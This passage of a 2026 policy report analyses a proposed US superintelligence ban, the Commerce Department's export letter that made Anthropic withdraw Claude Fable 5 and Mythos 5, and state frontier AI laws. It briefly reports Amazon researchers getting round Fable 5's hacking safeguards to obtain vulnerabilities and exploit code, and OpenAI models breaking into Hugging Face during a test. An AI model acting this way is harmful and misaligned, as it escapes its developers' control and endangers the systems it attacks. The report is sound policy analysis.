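The sponsors also present the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if they outpaced its safeguards. In 2025 Meta promised to "stop development", and OpenAI to "halt further development", if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely. The senator's office says none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise. Anthropic dropped its commitment to a unilateral pause in February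 2026, and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, criticised the decision in a public statement that November.

These promises were weak from the start because each company judged for itself whether its condition had been met and had a commercial reason to decide that it had not. Casar told reporters that relying on voluntary commitments based on the industry's own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call.

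Some executives have asked for a pause that binds everyone. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support one if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. A month later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, firmly supported trying to slow down, provided that other countries did the same. A federal law could stop their American competitors at the same time as their own companies, but it could not stop developers in China.

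### Whether a national ban only helps rivals

Cappelletti writes that one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions is that China might carry on while the United States slows down. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. His remark about other industries explains why the rules should be compulsory, but it doesn't answer this objection, because a superintelligence built in one country might endanger everyone, whereas unsafe aircraft mostly endanger passengers in the country that makes them.

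President Trump takes the objection furthest. In a speech to the United Nations the week of the unveiling, he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promised to keep the American lead. This assumes that the winner can control what it builds. If it can't, superintelligence would be a disaster for both China and the United States, whichever built it first.

The objection can survive without Trump's assumption, however, if a rival would be more careless. Suppose that American companies, left alone, have an 80 percent chance of building superintelligence within some period, and that it causes a catastrophe in 20 percent of cases. The total risk is 16 percent. Now suppose that the United States stops and a less careful rival continues, whose superintelligence would cause a catastrophe in 30 percent of cases. If *p* is the chance that the rival succeeds, the ban reduces the risk when:

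0.30 × *p* < 0.16

That holds as long as *p* is below about 53 percent. The figures are invented and incomplete. Including the rival's existing risk in the first case would strengthen the argument for a ban, while including the harm that a rival could do with a superintelligence it controlled would weaken it. But the inequality shows that the objection works only if the rival is reckless and has a good chance of succeeding without American companies to compete with.

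The second point is uncertain because an American ban would affect Chinese developers too. They would lose American research and products to learn from, and China might slow down if it no longer felt it was losing a race. But American researchers and investors could move abroad. The sponsors want export controls to help prevent the development of superintelligence anywhere, and these controls could keep advanced chips from a rival, at least for a while.

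Sanders's own answer is international agreements to ban superintelligence, which his bill would have the new department work on with the State Department. As a precedent, he cited the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan, a fierce anti-communist, negotiated with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and said "I think we can do that again now." Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that monitors the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

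However, the Reagan precedent can also be used to argue against a national ban. The United States began placing new missiles in Europe in 1983, and Reagan did not give them up until he and Gorbachev agreed to scrap that class of missile four years later. A supporter of the objection could conclude that America should keep building AI until China signs. The comparison fails if AI is dangerous to its owner before anyone uses it, because there may not be four years in which to bargain safely.

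Congress could instead write a ban that took effect only when China adopted an equivalent one. This would meet the condition that Hassabis and Amodei set, but it would offer no protection until then. A domestic ban might also persuade other governments that the United States was serious. ControlAI is working with legislators in several countries on similar bans, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, which reported on the group's campaign in the British Parliament. A British ban would add to the pressure for a treaty, but it would not resolve the objection about China unless China joined.

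### The politics of passing it

The bill has support from inside the companies it would restrict. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher on OpenAI's safety systems, who thought that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and was speaking only for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. We can't infer from a few endorsements what most employees think, but staff who believe a project could kill people may be more willing to report it to an enforcer.

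Some AI safety campaigners have not backed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but called for a more measured approach. He had earlier urged Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping to reach an enforceable agreement.

The potential coalition is wider than the Progressive Caucus. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, both oppose new data centres, and Bannon signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence. But voters who dislike data centres don't necessarily want to ban superintelligence. In a poll that Cappelletti cites, 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41 percent a year earlier. That concern supports S. 4214 more than it supports a ban on superintelligence.

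Sanders wanted the subject raised in the November midterm elections. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). Democrats won both houses and take control in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, a Transformer analysis, found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the industry's campaign groups did poorly while pro-safety groups did well. It concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

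The Sanders–Casar bill is stronger than most of the alternatives, and the new majority will not be enough by itself to enact it. Bills lapse if they have not passed when the old Congress ends in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. The Senate normally needs 60 of its 100 members to end debate. If the president then vetoes the bill, overriding the veto takes two thirds of those voting in each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives when everyone votes.

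Trump's term runs until January 2029, and he has given little sign that he would sign such a law. He told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. His administration also objects to the kind of agency that would enforce the ban. Two senior US officials co-hosted a meeting of the Group of 20 major economies that began at the start of September, two days before Sanders and Casar announced their bill. According to the news site Forkast, all the members endorsed principles that advise governments not to create new regulators specifically for AI.

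## The US order that made Anthropic withdraw two models, June 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration used a 2018 export law to take two of the world's most capable models off the market within hours, although it opposes new regulators for AI. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, calls the arrangement that has developed since then a de facto licensing system. No statute provides for such a system, and President Trump had signed an executive order disclaiming one ten days before the withdrawal.

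### A voluntary framework

The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to devise a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to designate the strongest models as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers in that time. Under it, a developer could let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners with officials. Because the test covers only hacking, a model that was dangerous for another reason, such as its skill in biology, would not qualify.

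The administration had considered stronger measures. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days of access, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Before that draft, some officials had publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The final text states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

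But that sentence limits only its own section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. A Just Security article on the order argued that the administration could not have imposed licensing anyway without a new law from Congress or an existing statute, and the Commerce Department soon relied on an existing statute.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The company explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners to use in defending computer systems.

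Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026).

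Lutnick required a separate licence before Anthropic could supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. American citizens and permanent residents could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

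Talks began at once, and the department eased the controls in two stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. It also let the company's foreign employees use that model again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

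Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. It also promised the government early access to its most capable future models, quick reports of new ways around its safeguards, and computing power for official tests. Lutnick kept the right to impose the controls again "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

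OpenAI limited the release of its next models, the GPT-5.6 series, without receiving such a letter. On 26 June it confirmed that, at the government's request, it would first release them only to a small group of partners known to the government. The company called this a short-term step and said it did not want such government vetting to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

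### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter was what trade lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department can use one to tell a company privately that certain transactions now need a licence, and the requirement applies immediately, with no public consultation. Officials had sent such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. But those letters concerned particular buyers, whereas this one applied to every foreigner.

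Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies the two powers that Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's own regulations also let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The firm thinks the models' hacking ability gives concern about this risk a factual basis, but it finds no precedent for using that concern to justify a worldwide rule, which would require a licence even for a law office in Canada.

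Both powers depend on there being an export or a similar transfer. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But if a French engineer on a temporary visa in Boston asks Fable 5 to check some code, the engineer receives only an answer and never sees the model's source code or its weights, which stay on the servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a considerable stretch to call this a release, partly because the department itself said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not reveal it.

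The department's legal position is not much stronger if the engineer goes home to Paris and uses the model remotely. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Mayer Brown found still posted on the department's website, officials did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use. The bill suggests that legislators thought the department lacked this power, though they may only have wanted to remove doubt.

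The department has two possible replies. One relies on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. If a foreign laboratory can copy much of what Fable 5 can do this way, access starts to resemble a transfer of the technology. The Harvard essay counters by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the regulations expressly exclude that version from the deemed-export rule.

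The other reply treats each of the model's answers as the export. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, which might cover working instructions for a cyberattack. This is probably the better argument, since an answer does reach the user. But it would justify controlling only dangerous answers, and Lutnick restricted the models themselves, even for uses such as drafting a contract.

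Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the case for control is clearest for the models' weights, because they are the technology itself. A rule about weights would hardly affect customers, who never receive them. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards. The letter's legal basis was therefore weakest for restricting customers, the group it affected most.

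Two Democrats and two Republicans also asked whether the Commerce Department had gone through the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). On 23 June an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the directive. A week later the department lifted the controls, which were most of what Legion wanted the court to undo.

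### Why it worked so quickly

Anthropic complied long before any judge could have considered these objections. It ran both models as a service, so it could end everyone's access without having to recover anything from its customers. The department only had to write to one company, and it didn't need to define AGI or measure training compute because Lutnick named the models. Anyone with an account could check whether Anthropic had obeyed.

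Anthropic also had too much to lose by defying the letter. It had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier, and its latest valuation was above $900 billion. If defiance had carried a hypothetical 1 percent chance of destroying the company, the expected loss to its owners would have been more than $9 billion. Two models that had been out for three days could hardly have earned that much in the weeks it took to settle the dispute. A refusal might also have put off investors and business customers, even if Anthropic had won in court.

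The same pressure explains why the government got more than it had a clear legal right to demand. No statute obliges Anthropic to show officials its future models or lend them computing power, but it agreed to do both while its best products were unavailable. OpenAI then agreed in advance to a restricted release. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a think tank's commentary, concludes that the voluntary order had become an involuntary system of preapproval. Two cases in one month support that reading. A developer who can lose a product on 90 minutes' notice has a strong reason to ask permission first, even if asking is officially optional.

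But the letter did not restrict most of what a ban on AGI would have to stop. Anthropic could keep training new models, including more capable ones, and its American staff could keep using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside the company. Restricting foreign customers does little to stop a model from acting against its developer's wishes. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July was an unreleased research prototype, according to Spencer Fane. A letter about foreign access would not have prevented the test in which this happened.

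A ban on training would also be harder to check. Customers notice when a service disappears, but they can't see what a company is computing in its data centres. An enforcer would need inspectors, records or informants. In this case, Anthropic cooperated and expected to get its models back. A company that believed it was close to superintelligence, and that the government would never let it continue, might behave quite differently. The episode is good evidence that a government can stop a known company from selling a model, but much weaker evidence that it could stop the same company from building one.

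### A last resort or a vendetta

Rozenshtein summarises the government's side of the dispute as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He thought the flaw made a cyber weapon operable, and presented the export controls as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product before safety.

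If that is accurate, speed was a reasonable priority. An attacker can quickly find and exploit a vulnerability, so a consultation lasting months would have been useless.

Anthropic disputes how serious the flaw was. It says several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its claim is specific enough for the government to check, and the department let Fable 5 return after one targeted improvement. Anthropic's account of the episode doesn't mention a request to withdraw the model, so it doesn't settle whether officials tried persuasion first, a question the four House members put to the department.

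Some critics suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, during a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June restrictions as proof that the designation had been right. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* expressed doubt that the model had seriously frightened officials and interpreted the restrictions as an attempt to hurt a company they disliked. The later request to OpenAI makes it less likely that hostility to Anthropic was the only motive. That request doesn't show that the companies were treated equally, since OpenAI could negotiate before its release, while Anthropic had to withdraw products already in use.

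Secrecy makes the suspicion hard to dispel, because a company can't show that officials misapplied a standard it has never seen. The public could read the June letter only because Bloomberg obtained and published it. The deadline for the framework passed on 1 August with no public result. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finished the framework early that month but declined to release it. In October, Conner still found it unclear which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

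Some critics of the letter still thought the government should have the power to block models. Earlier in June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. After the settlement, his company asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to set standards and a process. The charters in the Sanders–Casar bill would at least have a basis in statute, though a president could still appoint the people who decide on them.

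### Published weights

A similar letter would achieve much less against a developer that had already published its weights, because US export rules generally do not apply to published technology and software. The Harvard essay traces this exclusion to the free-speech values of the First Amendment. It suggests that Anthropic might have been able to invoke the exclusion because so many people used Fable 5, but that seems doubtful because nobody outside the company could download the model's weights.

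On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a standing rule on model weights, later known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Alongside limits on chip exports, it required licences to export the weights of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with at least 10^26 operations. *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that the rule exempted models with publicly released weights, so most open development remained outside it. A developer could have avoided the licence requirement by publishing a model's weights, which would also have made them available to the foreign governments the rule was meant to keep them from.

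In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation", and stopped enforcing it. By June 2026 the department had no working category for the weights of advanced models, so it sent a letter to a single company instead. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could create a temporary category covering any model above a stated technical level. Other developers would then know in advance which models needed a licence, but the exclusion for published technology would remain.

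Changing the exclusion would still leave a practical obstacle. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, observes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls have to work at particular chokepoints. The Commerce Department cannot recall copies people have already downloaded by sending a letter after publication. Its letter would have much less force against a developer in China, such as Moonshot, even before publication.

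The government's best time to act is before publication, while the developer still holds the only copies. The Commerce Department could then demand a licence for any transfer abroad. A developer could comply only by checking the nationality of everyone who downloaded the model and trusting them not to pass it on, and a model released on those terms would no longer be open. An order not to publish would raise the same constitutional question that encryption software raised in the 1990s. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) thinks recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

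Restricting only the hosted models may also send their users to open ones. Kimi K2.7, a later version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, was among the models that reproduced Fable 5's results in Anthropic's tests. The tests covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so they don't show that Kimi K2.7 could match Mythos 5. But those vulnerabilities were the stated reason for the shutdown, and anyone who had Kimi K2.7 could still find them after Fable 5 was withdrawn. In August five Democratic senators warned the administration that its unpredictable interventions gave customers more reason to adopt open-weight models from China.

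## California's vetoed SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. The bill would have applied before release, when outsiders had no copies to recall, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York passed a similar prohibition the next year and then replaced it with disclosure rules. The surviving state laws mostly require developers to publish a safety plan and follow it.

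### What SB 1047 would have forbidden

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so a developer could have used about 1.4 × 10^26 before the law applied, and twice that if the price of computing had halved. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold but not the $100 million threshold, which would have risen only with inflation. Developers could therefore have trained ever larger models outside the law as computing became cheaper.

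SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also covered harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

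The bill's ban was conditional, and developers would not have needed a license or other official approval to release a model. The developer would have had to test the model, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and hire an independent auditor every year. If the state's attorney general thought the developer had misjudged the risk, a court would have had to settle the dispute.

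The ban would also have applied to most use inside the company. A developer whose model was too dangerous to release could have kept training and testing it but could not have used it to write the company's software. Before starting to train a model, the developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly.

The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who used enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to cut them off. The smallest cluster that met the definition could perform 10^20 operations a second, so a training run of 10^26 operations would have taken it about 12 days at full speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40 percent. The definition also required data-centre connections of more than 100 gigabits a second, which excluded home computers linked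 over the ordinary internet.

If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, the maximum would have been $10 million, then $30 million. A court could also have awarded damages or ordered the developer to stop. It could have held affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their structure to escape the law, which would have made shell companies much less useful for avoiding liability.

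### Copies outside the developer's control

As introduced in February 2024, the bill treated any altered copy of a model as a derivative of the original, however much someone else had changed it. Developers who publish weights objected that they can't be responsible for what other people do with a model, because they can't switch off copies on other people's computers or foresee every use. In an essay for *Fortune* that August, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that the bill would punish developers for other people's misuse. She also thought that a compulsory "kill switch" would make programmers reluctant to build on open models, in case the models disappeared.

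Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, answered much of this with amendments. The final text defined a full shutdown as stopping a model's training and the operation of copies "controlled by" the developer. A company that had published its model's weights would not have had to shut down copies controlled by others.

The amendments also shifted responsibility for heavily altered models to whoever altered them. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model and taken on all the duties. The original developer would have remained responsible for smaller changes, but the bill required only reasonable care, not a guarantee that nobody would misuse the model.

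The final wording on smaller changes is odd because it counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At the 2024 prices, only runs between about 1.4 and 3 × 10^25 operations meet both conditions. Most fine-tuning costs far less. Fine-tuning that used 1% of the operations in a 10^26-operation run would cost about $700,000, so on a literal reading the altered copy would have been neither a derivative nor a new covered model.

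This looks like a drafting mistake, and I doubt a developer could have relied on it. The bill required the safety protocol to address the risks of every kind of later modification, expressly including the removal of a model's safeguards. A prosecutor could also have argued that the original model "materially enabled" whatever the altered copy did.

The amendments therefore dealt with shutdown much better than with release. Someone who wanted to publish weights still had to consider what strangers could do with them, which might differ from what they could do with an identical private model. Suppose that 1,000 people a year ask a model to help them commit a mass poisoning, and that 1 in 10,000 of those it helps succeeds. If the company hosts the model behind safeguards that block 99 percent of these requests, it can expect one attack every thousand years. If it publishes the weights and all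 1,000 people remove the safeguards, it can expect one every ten years. A court could reasonably allow the company to host the model but forbid it to publish the weights.

Li was right that developers can't control what strangers do with a model, but a developer who can't estimate what they will do has a weak case for a release that nobody can reverse. A stronger version of the objection is that "unreasonable risk" had no settled meaning for AI models, so a cautious lawyer might have advised against publishing a safe one. This may have affected few models, since even Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of 2024, was well below the bill's threshold.

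### The governor's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models and did not mention open source. He thought this focus could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, without considering whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

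Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before regulating AI, and he thought a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing. But he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

Senator Wiener's office replied that the veto left companies aiming to build extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". Wiener also noted that Newsom had criticized the bill as both too weak and too strict.

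Newsom's point about small models is sound, because compute is a crude measure of danger. His alternative, rules for high-risk settings, is less convincing. Such rules work when a known hospital or bank uses a system, but a developer who publishes weights doesn't know where people will use them. The rules would also do little about a model that was already dangerous in the laboratory.

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which used the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Wiener again sponsored the bill, and it followed the work of an expert group that Newsom convened after the veto, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 53 dropped the release ban, which suggests that the compute threshold alone did not make SB 1047 unacceptable to him.

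### New York's ban and its replacement

New York's legislature passed its own conditional ban in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, forbade a large developer to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The act used the same two thresholds as SB 1047 and applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training such models.

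It also covered a model distilled from a larger one if the computing cost more than $5 million. But it would usually not have applied to a small company that distilled somebody else's model, because the company would not have spent enough to count as a large developer.

Under the draft, a developer would be responsible for harm by a third party only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the third party's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The word "probable" would have protected many open-weight developers, because it is easy to foresee that somebody will remove a model's safeguards but much harder to prove that a massacre was a probable result. To apply the last condition, a court would have had to decide whether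 keeping the weights private counts as a security measure.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. In a memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), on 27 March 2026. They repealed the original article and replaced it with text largely copied from California's SB 53, which removed the ban on risky deployment and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

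### What the surviving laws require

SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework". The framework explains how the company tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them and how it decides whether to release a model. The company must also publish a report on each new model that summarizes the test results. Normally every three months, it must send the state a summary of its assessments of risks from using models internally. This is a large retreat from SB 1047, which would have banned internal use that was too risky, but officials will still learn something about models the public has never seen.

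Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It adds a yearly independent audit, and Illinois was the first state to require one, according to the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor may have no financial interest in the company and must see unredacted documents. But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, so a company with a lax framework could pass.

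| Law | Developers with the main duties | Release ban based on risk | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Model above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Yes | 72 hours | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Vetoed |
| RAISE Act, first version | Same model thresholds; over $100 million spent on training | Yes | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million | Replaced |
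| SB 53 | Model above 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million | No | 15 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, final version | Same as SB 53 | No | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | No | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 2028 |

The three state laws give developers 24 hours to alert the authorities if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as similar enough to form a de facto national standard, since leading developers operate in all three states.

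None of these laws forbids releasing a model because it is dangerous. New York and Illinois do bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Neither law provides for officials to reject a complete statement because they think the model is unsafe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company covered. New York had opened its register by November 2026. Enforcers will be able to use it to find whom to contact, but the companies it lists were already the easiest to find.

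A weaker conditional ban remains, because a company must comply with its own framework. If a company promises in its framework not to release a model that can help make a biological weapon, releasing one breaks the law. But the company writes the condition and may change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its commitment to a unilateral pause nearly eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and nothing in the law required the company to keep the commitment. The fine for a first violation is also small, at 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

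### Open weights under the surviving laws

The three laws have no exemption for open weights. They define deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes publishing its weights for download. An open-weight developer above the thresholds must therefore publish the same reports as a company that keeps its weights private. But the duty to protect weights from theft applies only to unreleased weights, and no developer has to be able to shut down a released model.

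Under SB 53, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a basic report and disclose serious incidents, but the fines for failing to do so apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A well-funded start-up or a volunteer group could therefore ignore these duties without risking those fines. According to SB 53's findings, smaller companies' models may become dangerous, and the state may then need another law.

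Responsibility for altered versions is less clear than in SB 1047. In California and New York, a person counts as a frontier developer only if they themselves use more than 10^26 operations of computing. Someone who downloads a model and fine-tunes it with little computing has no duties under either act. The original developer must report incidents involving "its" models, but neither act has a rule on whether an altered copy still counts as one of them.

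Hochul's memorandum implied that a developer might have to report incidents involving modified versions of its model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she wrote that when an unaffiliated third party has modified a model, the developer's report may describe the limits of what it knows. The final statute omits this sensible rule, so an open-weight developer can't be sure whether to report an incident it learned about from the news.

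The laws may require the developer to report the incident, but they do not make it pay for the harm. Their fines are for missing documents, false statements and failures to follow the developer's own framework. A victim would have to sue for negligence, and courts often ask whether the developer was careless and whether the stranger's conduct was foreseeable. The first version of the RAISE Act included provisions meant to settle those questions in advance.

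### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can override, or preempt, state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium that, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, would have stopped states from enforcing virtually any law that regulated AI. Its supporters in the Senate cut it to five years, tied it to federal broadband money, and exempted "generally applicable" laws, meaning roughly those that don't single out AI. The Senate then removed the provision by 99 to 1. That November, Republicans tried again to pass preemption, this time as part of the annual defence bill, but failed.

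The exemption would probably have preserved negligence law but not SB 53, because SB 53 applies specifically to AI developers. Victims could still have sued after a disaster, but the state would have lost its right to see developers' safety plans beforehand.

The institute objected most to the breadth of the moratorium and to the lack of federal rules to replace the state rules it removed. It compared the moratorium with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, in which Congress overrode state laws on airlines' rates, routes and services but left states free to regulate matters such as airport zoning. Governments had decades of experience with aircraft by then. The comparison supports narrow preemption of AI laws, although a supporter of the moratorium could answer that fifty different sets of state rules might do harm long before Congress had learned as much about AI.

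In December 2025, President Trump turned to an executive order. He told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, and he threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states that kept them. The order could not repeal state laws, and it didn't deter legislators for long. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported six months later that states were increasingly passing such laws, and Illinois enacted SB 315 the following month.

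The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, has contested every federal preemption move since the order. It argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about a president acting alone, but its claim about agencies is too broad, because their regulations can override state law where Congress has given them that power. The dispute is over whether any existing statute gives an agency that power over AI models.

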